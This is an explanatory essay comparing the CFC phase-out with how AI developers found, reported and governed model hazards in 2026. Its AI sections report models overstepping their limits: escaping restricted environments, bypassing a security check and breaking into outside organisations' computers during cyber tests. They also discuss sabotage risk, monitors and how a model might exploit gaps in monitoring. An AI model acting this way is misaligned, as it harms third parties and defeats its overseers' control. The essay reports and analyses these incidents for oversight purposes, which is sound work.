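In January 1988, four months after the treaty signing, the telephone company AT&T announced a replacement, a cleaner derived from citrus fruit that it had worked on with a small Florida firm. Other manufacturers changed their soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning, partly thanks to engineers at Ford in São Paulo, who had made a less corrosive soldering flux from local plants. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992, about 18% a year. Falkner notes that the chemical industry was still looking for a substitute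 when most electronics firms had begun to eliminate CFC solvents entirely.

The chemical companies were probably sincere in their warning. They had looked for another liquid with the same properties, and such a liquid was hard to find. Electronics engineers wanted clean boards, or boards that worked without cleaning, and had more ways to get them. Solvent was also a tiny part of the cost of their products, so they could afford to experiment, and they had no close ties to the firms that sold it.

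The refrigeration industry's use of ozone-depleting chemicals, by contrast, grew from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to over 480,000 in 1990, while manufacturers waited for their suppliers to provide a new refrigerant. American car makers were so late in switching that when DuPont planned to stop making CFCs in 1994, the US government asked it to continue for another year. About 140 million cars had air conditioners that ran on CFCs.

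Refrigerator makers could use hydrocarbons, which their chemical suppliers weren't offering. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German company to build refrigerators that used them. Germany's big manufacturers campaigned against these refrigerators and then adopted the technology, which had 90% of the German household market within about three years. The chemical company Hoechst had been counting on selling HFCs to those manufacturers. The suppliers had some grounds for caution, since hydrocarbons are flammable and American safety rules kept them out of US household refrigerators, but they had also been recommending their own products.

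### Engineers as judges

The treaty required governments to review their limits at least every four years, starting in 1990, with advice from expert panels. Tolba, then head of the UN Environment Programme, set up four panels in 1988, on science, environmental effects, technology and economics, and the last two later merged. Under the technology panel, separate committees dealt with solvents, refrigeration, halons and other uses. Engineers from companies and armed forces did much of the committees' work, which was to judge whether each use could do without CFCs, how soon, and at what cost.

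Users could see solutions that a chemist looking for a new compound would miss. The halon committee's co-chairs were Thomas Morehouse, who ran the US Air Force's halon phase-out, and Gary Taylor, who also chaired the committee that set American fire-protection standards for halon. About 90% of halon emissions came from its use in testing equipment and training people, not from putting out fires. Morehouse and Taylor organised the research and demonstrations needed to end both uses. Experts on the solvents committee showed that water sprinklers could safely protect most electronic equipment. Governments then ended halon production in 1994, two years before they ended CFC production.

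Morehouse and Taylor advised on a deadline that they would also help to meet, which is a conflict of roles, if not a financial one. Their dual role was useful in this case because they could act on their own findings. Andersen and colleagues describe several similar cases. Andersen himself co-chaired the solvents committee and, at the same time, the Pentagon committee that approved alternatives to CFC solvents.

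Financial interests were more of a problem. Tolba favoured experts from organisations that had pledged to give up the chemicals. This excluded people whose employers wanted to keep selling CFCs, but still allowed those whose employers wanted to sell HCFCs. In 1995 the panel reported that phasing out HCFCs by 2015 was technically feasible but would cost too much, since much of the equipment would still be working. Governments settled on 2020, and allowed supplies for existing machines for another ten years.

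Falkner doesn't show that anyone on the panel distorted the findings, and scrapping a working air conditioner is expensive. But much of that cost existed because companies had kept expanding HCFC production after 1988, when scientists were already warning that the most common HCFC might prove unacceptable. A panel that takes existing equipment as given will tend to favour the companies that sold it.

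The safeguards were fairly simple. Members served as technical experts, not as company representatives, the panels published their findings without government censorship, and governments made the decisions. In 2012 governments also adopted written rules on disclosing conflicts of interest. Andersen and colleagues say the panels have remained independent, but they are assessing their own work, since Andersen and Suely Carvalho co-chaired the technology panel and Marco González ran the treaty's secretariat. Falkner's report that companies kept lobbying governments hard is better evidence, because companies would have had less need to lobby if they had controlled the advice.

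The members' competing interests probably helped as much as any rule. A solvent maker would have found it hard to claim that CFC-113 was indispensable when an AT&T engineer sat on the same committee. But where producers and users both preferred HCFCs, as in refrigeration, no member had a commercial reason to object.

### What governments caught late

The 1987 treaty didn't cover HCFCs. At the London meeting, governments set a non-binding goal of ending their use by 2040, or by 2020 if possible. At Copenhagen they set binding dates of 2020 for most uses and 2030 for air conditioners in large buildings. They brought the phase-out forward again in 2007.

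HFCs contain no chlorine and hardly affect ozone, but they are strong greenhouse gases. This problem was at least partly foreseeable, since Veerabhadran Ramanathan had shown in 1975 that CFCs trap heat, and the treaty's preamble mentions the climate. Governments and companies were in a hurry to replace CFCs and postponed dealing with the warming effect of HFCs.

The substitutes were still an improvement for the climate. A kilogram of HCFC-22 causes about a sixth as much warming as a kilogram of CFC-12, and by 2017 HFCs had replaced ozone-depleting chemicals in only about 15% of their former uses. But by 2016 HFC consumption was rising by 10–15% a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). That October, governments meeting in Kigali agreed to cut HFCs by 80–85% in stages ending between 2036 and 2047. Without the agreement, yearly HFC emissions would have nearly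 tripled between 2020 and 2050. HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023, and 175 of the treaty's 198 members have ratified the amendment.

McFarland, an atmospheric scientist at DuPont, which was selling both HCFCs and HFCs, joined the small group led by Guus Velders whose 2007 paper calculated how much the ozone treaty had benefited the climate. Andersen and colleagues credit that paper with helping to bring about the faster HCFC phase-out, and a second paper from the Velders team with motivating the Kigali agreement to phase down HFCs.

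Governments caught another problem, illegal production of CFC-11, only because scientists measured the air instead of relying on what countries reported. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues announced in *Nature* that CFC-11 was disappearing from the atmosphere much more slowly than before. With no emissions, the amount would fall by about 1.9% a year. Old foam and equipment leak, so the real decline was slower than that, but leaks from a shrinking stock should not suddenly increase. Montzka's group calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or a quarter, after 2012, even though countries had been reporting almost no production since 2006.

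The next year Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced about half of the increase to eastern China, using data from stations in South Korea and Japan. The Korean station belongs to the network that grew out of the Atmospheric Lifetime Experiment, which the CFC makers paid for in the 1970s. Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency had found Chinese foam factories that used CFC-11. By 2019 global emissions had dropped back sharply.

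Detecting the increase in CFC emissions still took about six years, and part of it was never located because other regions had too few monitoring stations. Those regions still need more stations. According to the Ozone Secretariat, governments discussed new ones, mainly for the global South, at their November 2026 meeting but could not agree on the arrangements. They also discussed HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, because atmospheric measurements still don't match the emissions countries report.

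### The ozone layer now

The treaty has ended about 99.5% of the production and use of ozone-depleting chemicals. If countries keep to current policies, ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates come from the official 2022 assessment, as reported in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full report of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of the year.

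The ozone hole varies too much from year to year for a single year to show progress. In 2025 it was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, with a peak loss more than a quarter below the 1990–2010 average, according to WMO (2026). In 2026 it was the biggest in a decade, which NOAA attributes mainly to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica.

One exemption in the treaty may slow the recovery. The treaty doesn't limit ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up as raw material for other products, because governments assumed that very little would escape. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery* (2026) puts the losses at around 3.6% of production, compared with 0.5% in its reference case, and production is growing. If nothing changes, the ozone layer over the middle latitudes could recover about seven years later, in roughly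 2047 instead of 2040.

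## What hazards have AI developers' own researchers reported?

AI developers' researchers have mostly reported models that break rules to finish a task. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Anthropic's staff still judge the risk of catastrophe low. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' risk reports, agrees, but thinks Anthropic's arguments are too weak to rule out a larger danger. Like the CFC makers' chemists in early 1974, these researchers have found real parts of a hazard, but nobody can yet be sure whether they have missed something decisive.

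### How staff find a hazard

Before releasing a model, developers give it difficult or tempting tasks to see what it can do and whether it breaks rules. Outside evaluators sometimes run their own tests. In June 2026, METR ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that had been too hard for every public model METR had tried, and the tasks weren't hard enough to find the limit of its abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

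For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had access to the model for ten working days to run a few tests. Anthropic didn't pay METR for this work, but it could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. Outside tests of this kind are useful, but much of their evidence still comes from the developer.

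Tests also miss problems, because a model may behave differently during a week of real work than in a short exercise. Anthropic's employees usually get a new model before customers do, so monitoring their use gives the company another chance to find problems. Automated systems, often other AI models, read records of what the model did and pass suspicious cases to people. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of misalignment risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

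Anthropic then collects the evidence in a risk report. METR and an internal team whose job is to find weaknesses in such arguments each wrote a critical review of the first report. Anthropic publishes the reports with some confidential passages removed.

### Which steps does the law require?

California and the European Union now require some of this. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and explain how far outside evaluators took part. They must send the state a summary of each assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger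 of death or serious injury.

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but signing it is a straightforward way for a developer to show that it complies with the binding AI Act. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model's risks and how they manage them. They must bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. They report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

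OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets both sets of rules. It covers risks of severe harm, including incidents that kill more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. OpenAI applies the framework to models it has released, but only in some cases to models it uses internally. For internal models, it looks at the risk that the models get around oversight.

Developers must therefore assess catastrophic risks and report the worst incidents to officials. California doesn't require an outside review, and neither set of rules requires developers to tell the public about each incident. If a model breaks into a company's computers without injuring anyone, that may not count as a critical safety incident in California. Anthropic's long public risk reports, and most of the disclosures described below, go beyond these requirements.

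### The pilot report of October 2025

Anthropic published its first risk report to practice for duties it expected to have later under its own safety policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage was "very low, but not completely negligible". The report defined sabotage as actions that a misaligned model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might deliberately do poor safety research or plant a weakness in code for a later model to exploit.

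Their main claims were that Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model when they began writing, was unreliable on complex tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. They supported these claims with capability tests, observations of released models, and experiments in which researchers deliberately made models misaligned to see whether their tests would detect it.

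METR agreed with the rating. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR staff read an unredacted draft of the report, interviewed key employees and asked whether anyone at the company had blown the whistle about the report or the evidence behind it. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Some of the issues in the final version were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more than 11 of the original 23.

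METR disagreed mainly about whether the model would have to write down a bad intention before acting on it. Much of the evidence came from reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. METR thought Opus 4 might do "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that never appeared there. METR considered this unlikely and didn't think such reasoning would lead to significant sabotage, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

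Bowman and colleagues report that the process supported changes to Anthropic's training meant to make models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. But the report was already somewhat out of date when it appeared on 28 October, because Anthropic (2025) had relied mainly on evidence up to 20 August, when it sent the draft to reviewers.

### The February 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) was the first under a new version of its safety policy and covered the company's models as a whole, including those it used only internally. The report rated the sabotage risk "very low but not negligible". Most of the analysis was about Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding and other work.

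Anthropic's argument had four parts. Earlier models trained in similar ways hadn't shown dangerous goals, and tests of Opus 4.6 hadn't found any either. Anthropic also thought the model wasn't capable enough to have fooled those tests, and that it couldn't do much complex reasoning without writing it down. As in the pilot, much of the reassurance rested on the model's limited abilities.

Anthropic also said it would consider serious sabotage "highly plausible" if models routinely did important technical work with very little human oversight, as senior employees do. The likelihood would then depend on the models' goals and how well people monitored them. Oversight could gradually fall to this level without any change in the models' goals, because employees found the models useful and checked their work less often.

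Anthropic had set out the case for Opus 4.6 separately in its *Sabotage Risk Report*. In March, METR (2026) published two reviews of the report, one of the 11 February version and one of a revision METR had received on 3 March.

METR's sharpest criticism that spring was of another part of the February report, which covered the risk from AI systems that automate research and development. Anthropic had rated this risk "very low", based partly on a survey of how its employees used the model. METR found that the sample was small and the questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the rating on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of what people had learned since the model's release, including from METR's own tests.

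The rating was probably right, but Anthropic's method might have given a more dangerous model the same rating.

### The August 2026 report

On 14 August Anthropic published a report on its models up to 15 July. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It also disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that seemed more powerful than Mythos and that it didn't plan to release.

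Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a more formal argument than its predecessors. It separates misalignment that staff already know about from two unknown kinds, one that affects a model's behaviour almost everywhere and one that appears only in certain situations. The risk from each kind depends roughly on three things multiplied together:

chance that the model has it × harm it would do if nothing stopped it × chance that safeguards fail

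The first factor is high for known misalignment because Anthropic's staff have already seen examples, so the argument for that kind depends on the harm being small and the safeguards working. Anthropic thinks unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to exist, but that safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it does.

Most of these estimates depend on the further claim that the models probably can't evade oversight without leaving evidence. If that's true, not having found a plot is good evidence that there isn't one. If it's false, several of the factors are wrong at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three factors is 10%, with harm measured as a share of the worst possible outcome. The product is 0.1%. If the model were good at hiding, each factor might be 50%, for a product of 12.5%. Even a 5% chance of that would raise the overall figure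 to about 0.7%, seven times the original estimate. One of the limitations Anthropic lists for its case is that hidden abilities may be stronger than the company expects.

Anthropic also argues that a misaligned model would probably need several attempts to do serious harm, and that its monitors would catch at least one. If monitors catch a share p of attempts, the chance that they catch at least one of n is

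1 − (1 − p)^n

If a monitor has a 20% chance of catching each attempt, it has an 89% chance of catching at least one in ten, so even a mediocre monitor can be valuable. But this calculation assumes that each attempt has the same independent chance of being caught, which would not hold if a model found a gap in the monitoring and made all ten attempts there.

The August report described a safeguard that had failed without Anthropic noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic revised its February judgement about chemical and biological weapons of known kinds. The gap may have done no harm, since contractors seem an unlikely source of attacks, but Anthropic was mistaken about its own protections when it called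 that risk "very low but not negligible" in February.

Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, said in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the company had revealed alarming things it didn't have to disclose. He found Anthropic's report moderately reassuring on the whole, assuming the company hadn't left out anything worse.

### What METR concluded in the autumn

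In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's best guess was that Anthropic's "low" risk rating was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

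The reason for the low rating matters because models are becoming more capable. A safeguard may still work on a more capable model, but a limit on ability disappears once the developer builds one. DuPont's 1986 assurance had a similar weakness, since it held only if CFC emissions stayed near their level at the time, and they were rising. Anthropic's rating applied to its models as of mid-July, and METR had tested Mythos 5.1 by the time it published this review on 20 October.

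The review wasn't a full audit. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact or veto their review. Anthropic used neither right, and they didn't change their conclusions while it checked the review. The review is very critical, which suggests that Anthropic wasn't using its veto to get a favourable verdict, at least this time.

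Anthropic has since given six METR staff almost as much access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team has, and it has no veto over their risk analysis, according to a Japanese report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

In November METR published findings from a high-access assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could therefore be right that the danger has been low so far and still be late in responding to the early warning.

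Readers can't check much of the evidence behind this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. That's a reasonable concern, since publishing such details might well increase the risk. But the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement as well as Anthropic's.

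Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, thinks auditors need more than access. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she points out that companies don't yet make standard claims about risk that an auditor could show to be true or false. If a model does well on an alignment test, it may be better behaved, or its training may have taught it to pass the test. Even an evaluator with full access might be unable to tell which.

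### Anthropic's models in real systems

The incidents that led Anthropic to change its rating occurred during cybersecurity tests. An evaluation company had built simulated systems for Claude models to attack. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers.

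Anthropic's staff found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what models did, and the company disclosed the incidents on 30 July. The search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. These transcripts included a fourth incident, which happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, said that the company had notified everyone affected. The public learned of the earliest known incident about eight months after it happened, and Anthropic might have taken longer to find it if staff had not been preparing for an outside review.

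Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. An automated first stage looked for signs of internet access and selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. This search reduces the chance that there are many similar cases. But the first stage could miss an incident that lacked those signs, and Anthropic was using one of its own models to judge what its models had done.

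At first Anthropic put too much weight on the configuration mistake. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that the company told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a result of the mistake, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later backed away from this claim. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that the company could have handled the letter better. The mistake explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they carried on despite signs that the systems were real. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both tendencies in documents about earlier models.

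Anthropic's researchers knew about the behaviour before they knew that it had affected anyone outside the company. They had reported it as something that happened in tests, and some of those tests later turned out to involve real computers.

### An incident that government testers found

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported a separate incident with Mythos 5. The institute's testers had deliberately given the model internet access and set it a hacking exercise in a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

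The internet access was intentional, so a configuration mistake can't explain this case. The account is also easier to trust because the testers had their own records and no product to sell. They had turned off the safeguards Anthropic uses in its public models, so the figure of one in five doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

Anthropic took longer to assess the incident. It raised its misalignment rating on 14 August before it had reviewed the institute's transcripts, and it hadn't finished reviewing them when it published its analysis of the other four incidents in September. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on 23 October, together with an independent report. By then METR had published its review of the "low" rating.

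### OpenAI withdraws a model

OpenAI's clearest example of staff finding a hazard through everyday use came in the spring and summer of 2026. The company gave some employees access to a model that could work on a problem for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. They saw it do things that OpenAI hadn't seen in its tests before deployment. OpenAI withdrew the model, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

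OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described the model's persistence as the main cause. Earlier models usually gave up when they ran into a restriction, but this one kept looking for a way past it. In one case, staff had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public posting. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent about an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment to do so. In another case, it got around a security check and openly described doing so in its reasoning.

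OpenAI's old controls checked each action separately, so a model could do something forbidden through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. The new monitor checks the whole sequence and can stop the model and alert the user. When OpenAI reran some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and staff judged the missed ones to be minor. The reruns are imperfect evidence because the model doesn't behave the same way each time and OpenAI couldn't recreate the original conditions exactly.

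OpenAI published this account on 20 July, several weeks after it had restored access. Before then, the only evidence outsiders had seen was the model's public posting, which other participants in the benchmark noticed and whose result they used in their own entries. They couldn't have known from the posting that a model had escaped its restrictions, and they had no way to check the rest of OpenAI's account.

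### OpenAI's pause in August

In July OpenAI also disclosed that models had escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on work that could execute code or use tools with internet access.

OpenAI's staff then found a different problem when their tests of Astra, an unreleased model, showed large advances in coding and hacking. On the evening of 6 August, the company concluded that it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, a threshold in its safety policy. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

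On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it did smaller runs to check the models' behaviour.

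*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the changes to OpenAI's monitoring. The earlier monitoring concentrated on the work OpenAI considered riskiest and left out some training and other runs in which models used tools. For models above a certain level of ability, the new system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the system's most serious alerts is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers.

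The pause is the best example so far of a conditional pledge that a developer kept. Fortune reports that OpenAI's policy had committed it to pausing development once a model reached the critical threshold. OpenAI paused when it couldn't rule out that a model had reached it. DuPont's 1975 promise to stop making CFCs had no threshold, and the company spent years arguing that the evidence wasn't good enough. However, OpenAI itself set the threshold and decided when the model might have reached it and when to resume. Outsiders couldn't observe the training to confirm that it had stopped.

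Anthropic had said a few days earlier that it didn't need to pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its August report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* presents this as a reversal, since Anthropic had usually been more cautious in public than OpenAI. The difference soon became smaller. Cotra notes that by late September both companies had reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety.

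## Do AI companies resist the warnings their researchers give?

AI companies resist some of the rules that would follow from their researchers' warnings, but they rarely deny the danger as the CFC makers did. In the 2026 American elections, OpenAI's president and investors funded a campaign against state AI laws, while Anthropic gave money to a group that wants stricter ones. There is good evidence that technology companies have suppressed unfavorable research about social media, but much less evidence that they have suppressed research about AI safety. Some critics make the opposite charge, that AI companies exaggerate the risk of future catastrophes because alarm helps their business.

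### Lobbying and campaign money

DuPont fought limits on CFCs with advertisements and a lobbying group, the Alliance. AI companies also spend heavily on lobbying. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reports that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, and that Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. For the second quarter of 2026, the campaign group Issue One lists lobbying spending of nearly $6 million by Meta, $5.3 million by Alphabet (Google's parent), about $3 million by Microsoft, $1.97 million by Anthropic and $1.2 million by OpenAI. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta again led the large technology companies in the third quarter, with $5.9 million.

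Companies that depend mainly on AI are increasing their lobbying spending fastest. Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and $1.56 million a year later, according to Fortune (2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than a year before.

These totals don't show what the companies asked for, because American lobbying disclosures list subjects but not positions. Meta's total also covers lobbying about its social networks. Anthropic lobbied on subjects including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".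 If Anthropic's public position is sincere, that isn't true of its spending.

Election spending is easier to interpret because the groups involved state their aims. Most of it goes through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The first big one for AI, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and investors (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). It planned to spend $125 million in 2026 to elect people who favour lighter regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the goal more bluntly as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

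A rival network, Public First, wants tighter rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. The company has given $40 million to the associated nonprofit, Public First Action, and Anthropic (2026) says that none of this money can be used to influence elections. But a group that receives $40 million for public education can spend more of its other money on candidates.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts total political donations from AI developers and key individuals at over $180 million. The centre worries about how much political influence a few rich people and companies are trying to buy, and the total is a fair measure of that. But it is a poor guide to how much companies resist safety rules, because it combines Anthropic's donations with those from OpenAI's side.

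The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law. This looks like a fight over a specific rule. By late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Sledge attributes this caution to public anger about data centres and jobs.

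White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calculates that cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together spent $250 million, and that most of what they spent in competitive races backed losers. Most Republicans whom the AI groups supported lost, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. White says that much of the crypto industry's power in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of being the next target. The losses suggest that this fear should now be weaker, but the spending could still do harm, because election results don't show when a legislator drops a bill out of fear.

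### How do the companies differ?

Anthropic has asked for the most regulation. It wants governments to be able to verify companies' safety claims, fine them, and slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. It has also supported state laws that make developers disclose more.

OpenAI's record is more mixed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress in 2023 to license the most powerful models. The next year the company opposed a California safety bill, SB 1047, arguing that such rules should be federal. Anthropic thought the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it. OpenAI's president can also give money to causes the company doesn't formally endorse, and those donations should be considered separately from the company's positions, although lawmakers may not make that distinction.

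The CFC makers also opposed state bills in the 1970s because they thought only the federal government had the expertise. This argument is reasonable if federal rules follow, but if they don't, a company that makes it ends up with no rules.

Meta has resisted more openly. In July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed. The companies want different things, and some of their leaders and investors are funding rival political groups, so it makes little sense to ask whether "the AI industry" is behaving like DuPont.

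### Counting influence in the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, June 2026) lists 27 methods by which AI companies can bend regulation in their favour, from lobbying and hiring former officials to ignoring existing laws. The researchers found 249 instances of these methods in 100 news articles.

The count depends heavily on the choice of articles. Of the 100 articles, 25 came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum, and 75 came from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in about ten articles in the first group (40%) and two in the second (3%). The articles were also hard to label. Two people read each one separately, and before they discussed their answers, they had chosen exactly the same methods for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled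 their differences by discussion, but another team might well get a different total.

For safety warnings, the bigger problem is what counts as a method. The list includes playing down risks, which is what people usually mean by industry doubt, but also hyping AI's abilities and posing as a guardian of safety without meaningful action. A company could therefore be counted whether it denied a danger or announced one. The Reuters articles also end in March 2025, before the super PACs existed.

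Birhane and colleagues say their results can't show whether any of these methods changed a law. Their study is more useful as a record of the arguments that reach the news. The most common argument, found in 16 of the 100 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. A rarer one, and the closest match to DuPont's case for delay, was that regulators should wait until the technology matures. People can make either argument without disputing a scientific finding.

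### Who pays for outside research?

Large technology companies fund a minority of academic AI research. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) looked for funders in the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share with industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, when the data end.

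Other researchers pay more attention to these papers, though the headline comparison exaggerates the difference. In that comparison, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, against 4% of papers with public or nonprofit funding and 2% of papers with no funding. These percentages come from each group's h-index, the largest number h for which h papers have at least h citations each. Industry-funded papers had an h-index of 570, which is 12% of the group's 4,801 papers. Papers with public or nonprofit funding had an h-index of 893, which is 4% of 25,190 papers.

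That comparison isn't fair, because a paper needed 570 citations to count in the first group and 893 in the second. Dividing a group's h-index by its number of papers also favours the smaller group, because the h-index grows more slowly than the number of papers. The medians are a better guide. They were 86 citations for industry-funded papers, 44 for publicly funded papers and 10 for unfunded papers. That gap is still large, but it may be because companies pick strong researchers or work on popular subjects.

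The study also describes industry-funded research as increasingly insular because it cites other industry-funded papers more often than expected. But publicly funded papers and unfunded papers each cite their own category even more disproportionately.

None of this shows whether the money changed anyone's conclusions. The study doesn't separate safety research from the rest, and a paper written entirely by a company's own staff may list no funder and so count as unfunded. Testing for bias would require comparing both groups' answers to the same safety questions.

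*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) cites work showing that researchers paid by the tobacco industry linked passive smoking to lung cancer less often than others did. This can happen without anyone cheating, because a company can choose researchers whose methods or views already suit it and let the funding advance their careers, without interfering in their work. For instance, an AI developer might fund people who think better monitoring will make powerful models safe, but not people who think companies should stop training them. The published research would then favor monitoring, even if all the researchers were honest.

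Like AI developers, CFC makers chose their own research projects, yet they funded measurements of chlorine monoxide that supported the case against CFCs. So industry money doesn't always corrupt research. But outsiders could check those results, which is harder when a finding depends on an AI developer's internal transcripts.

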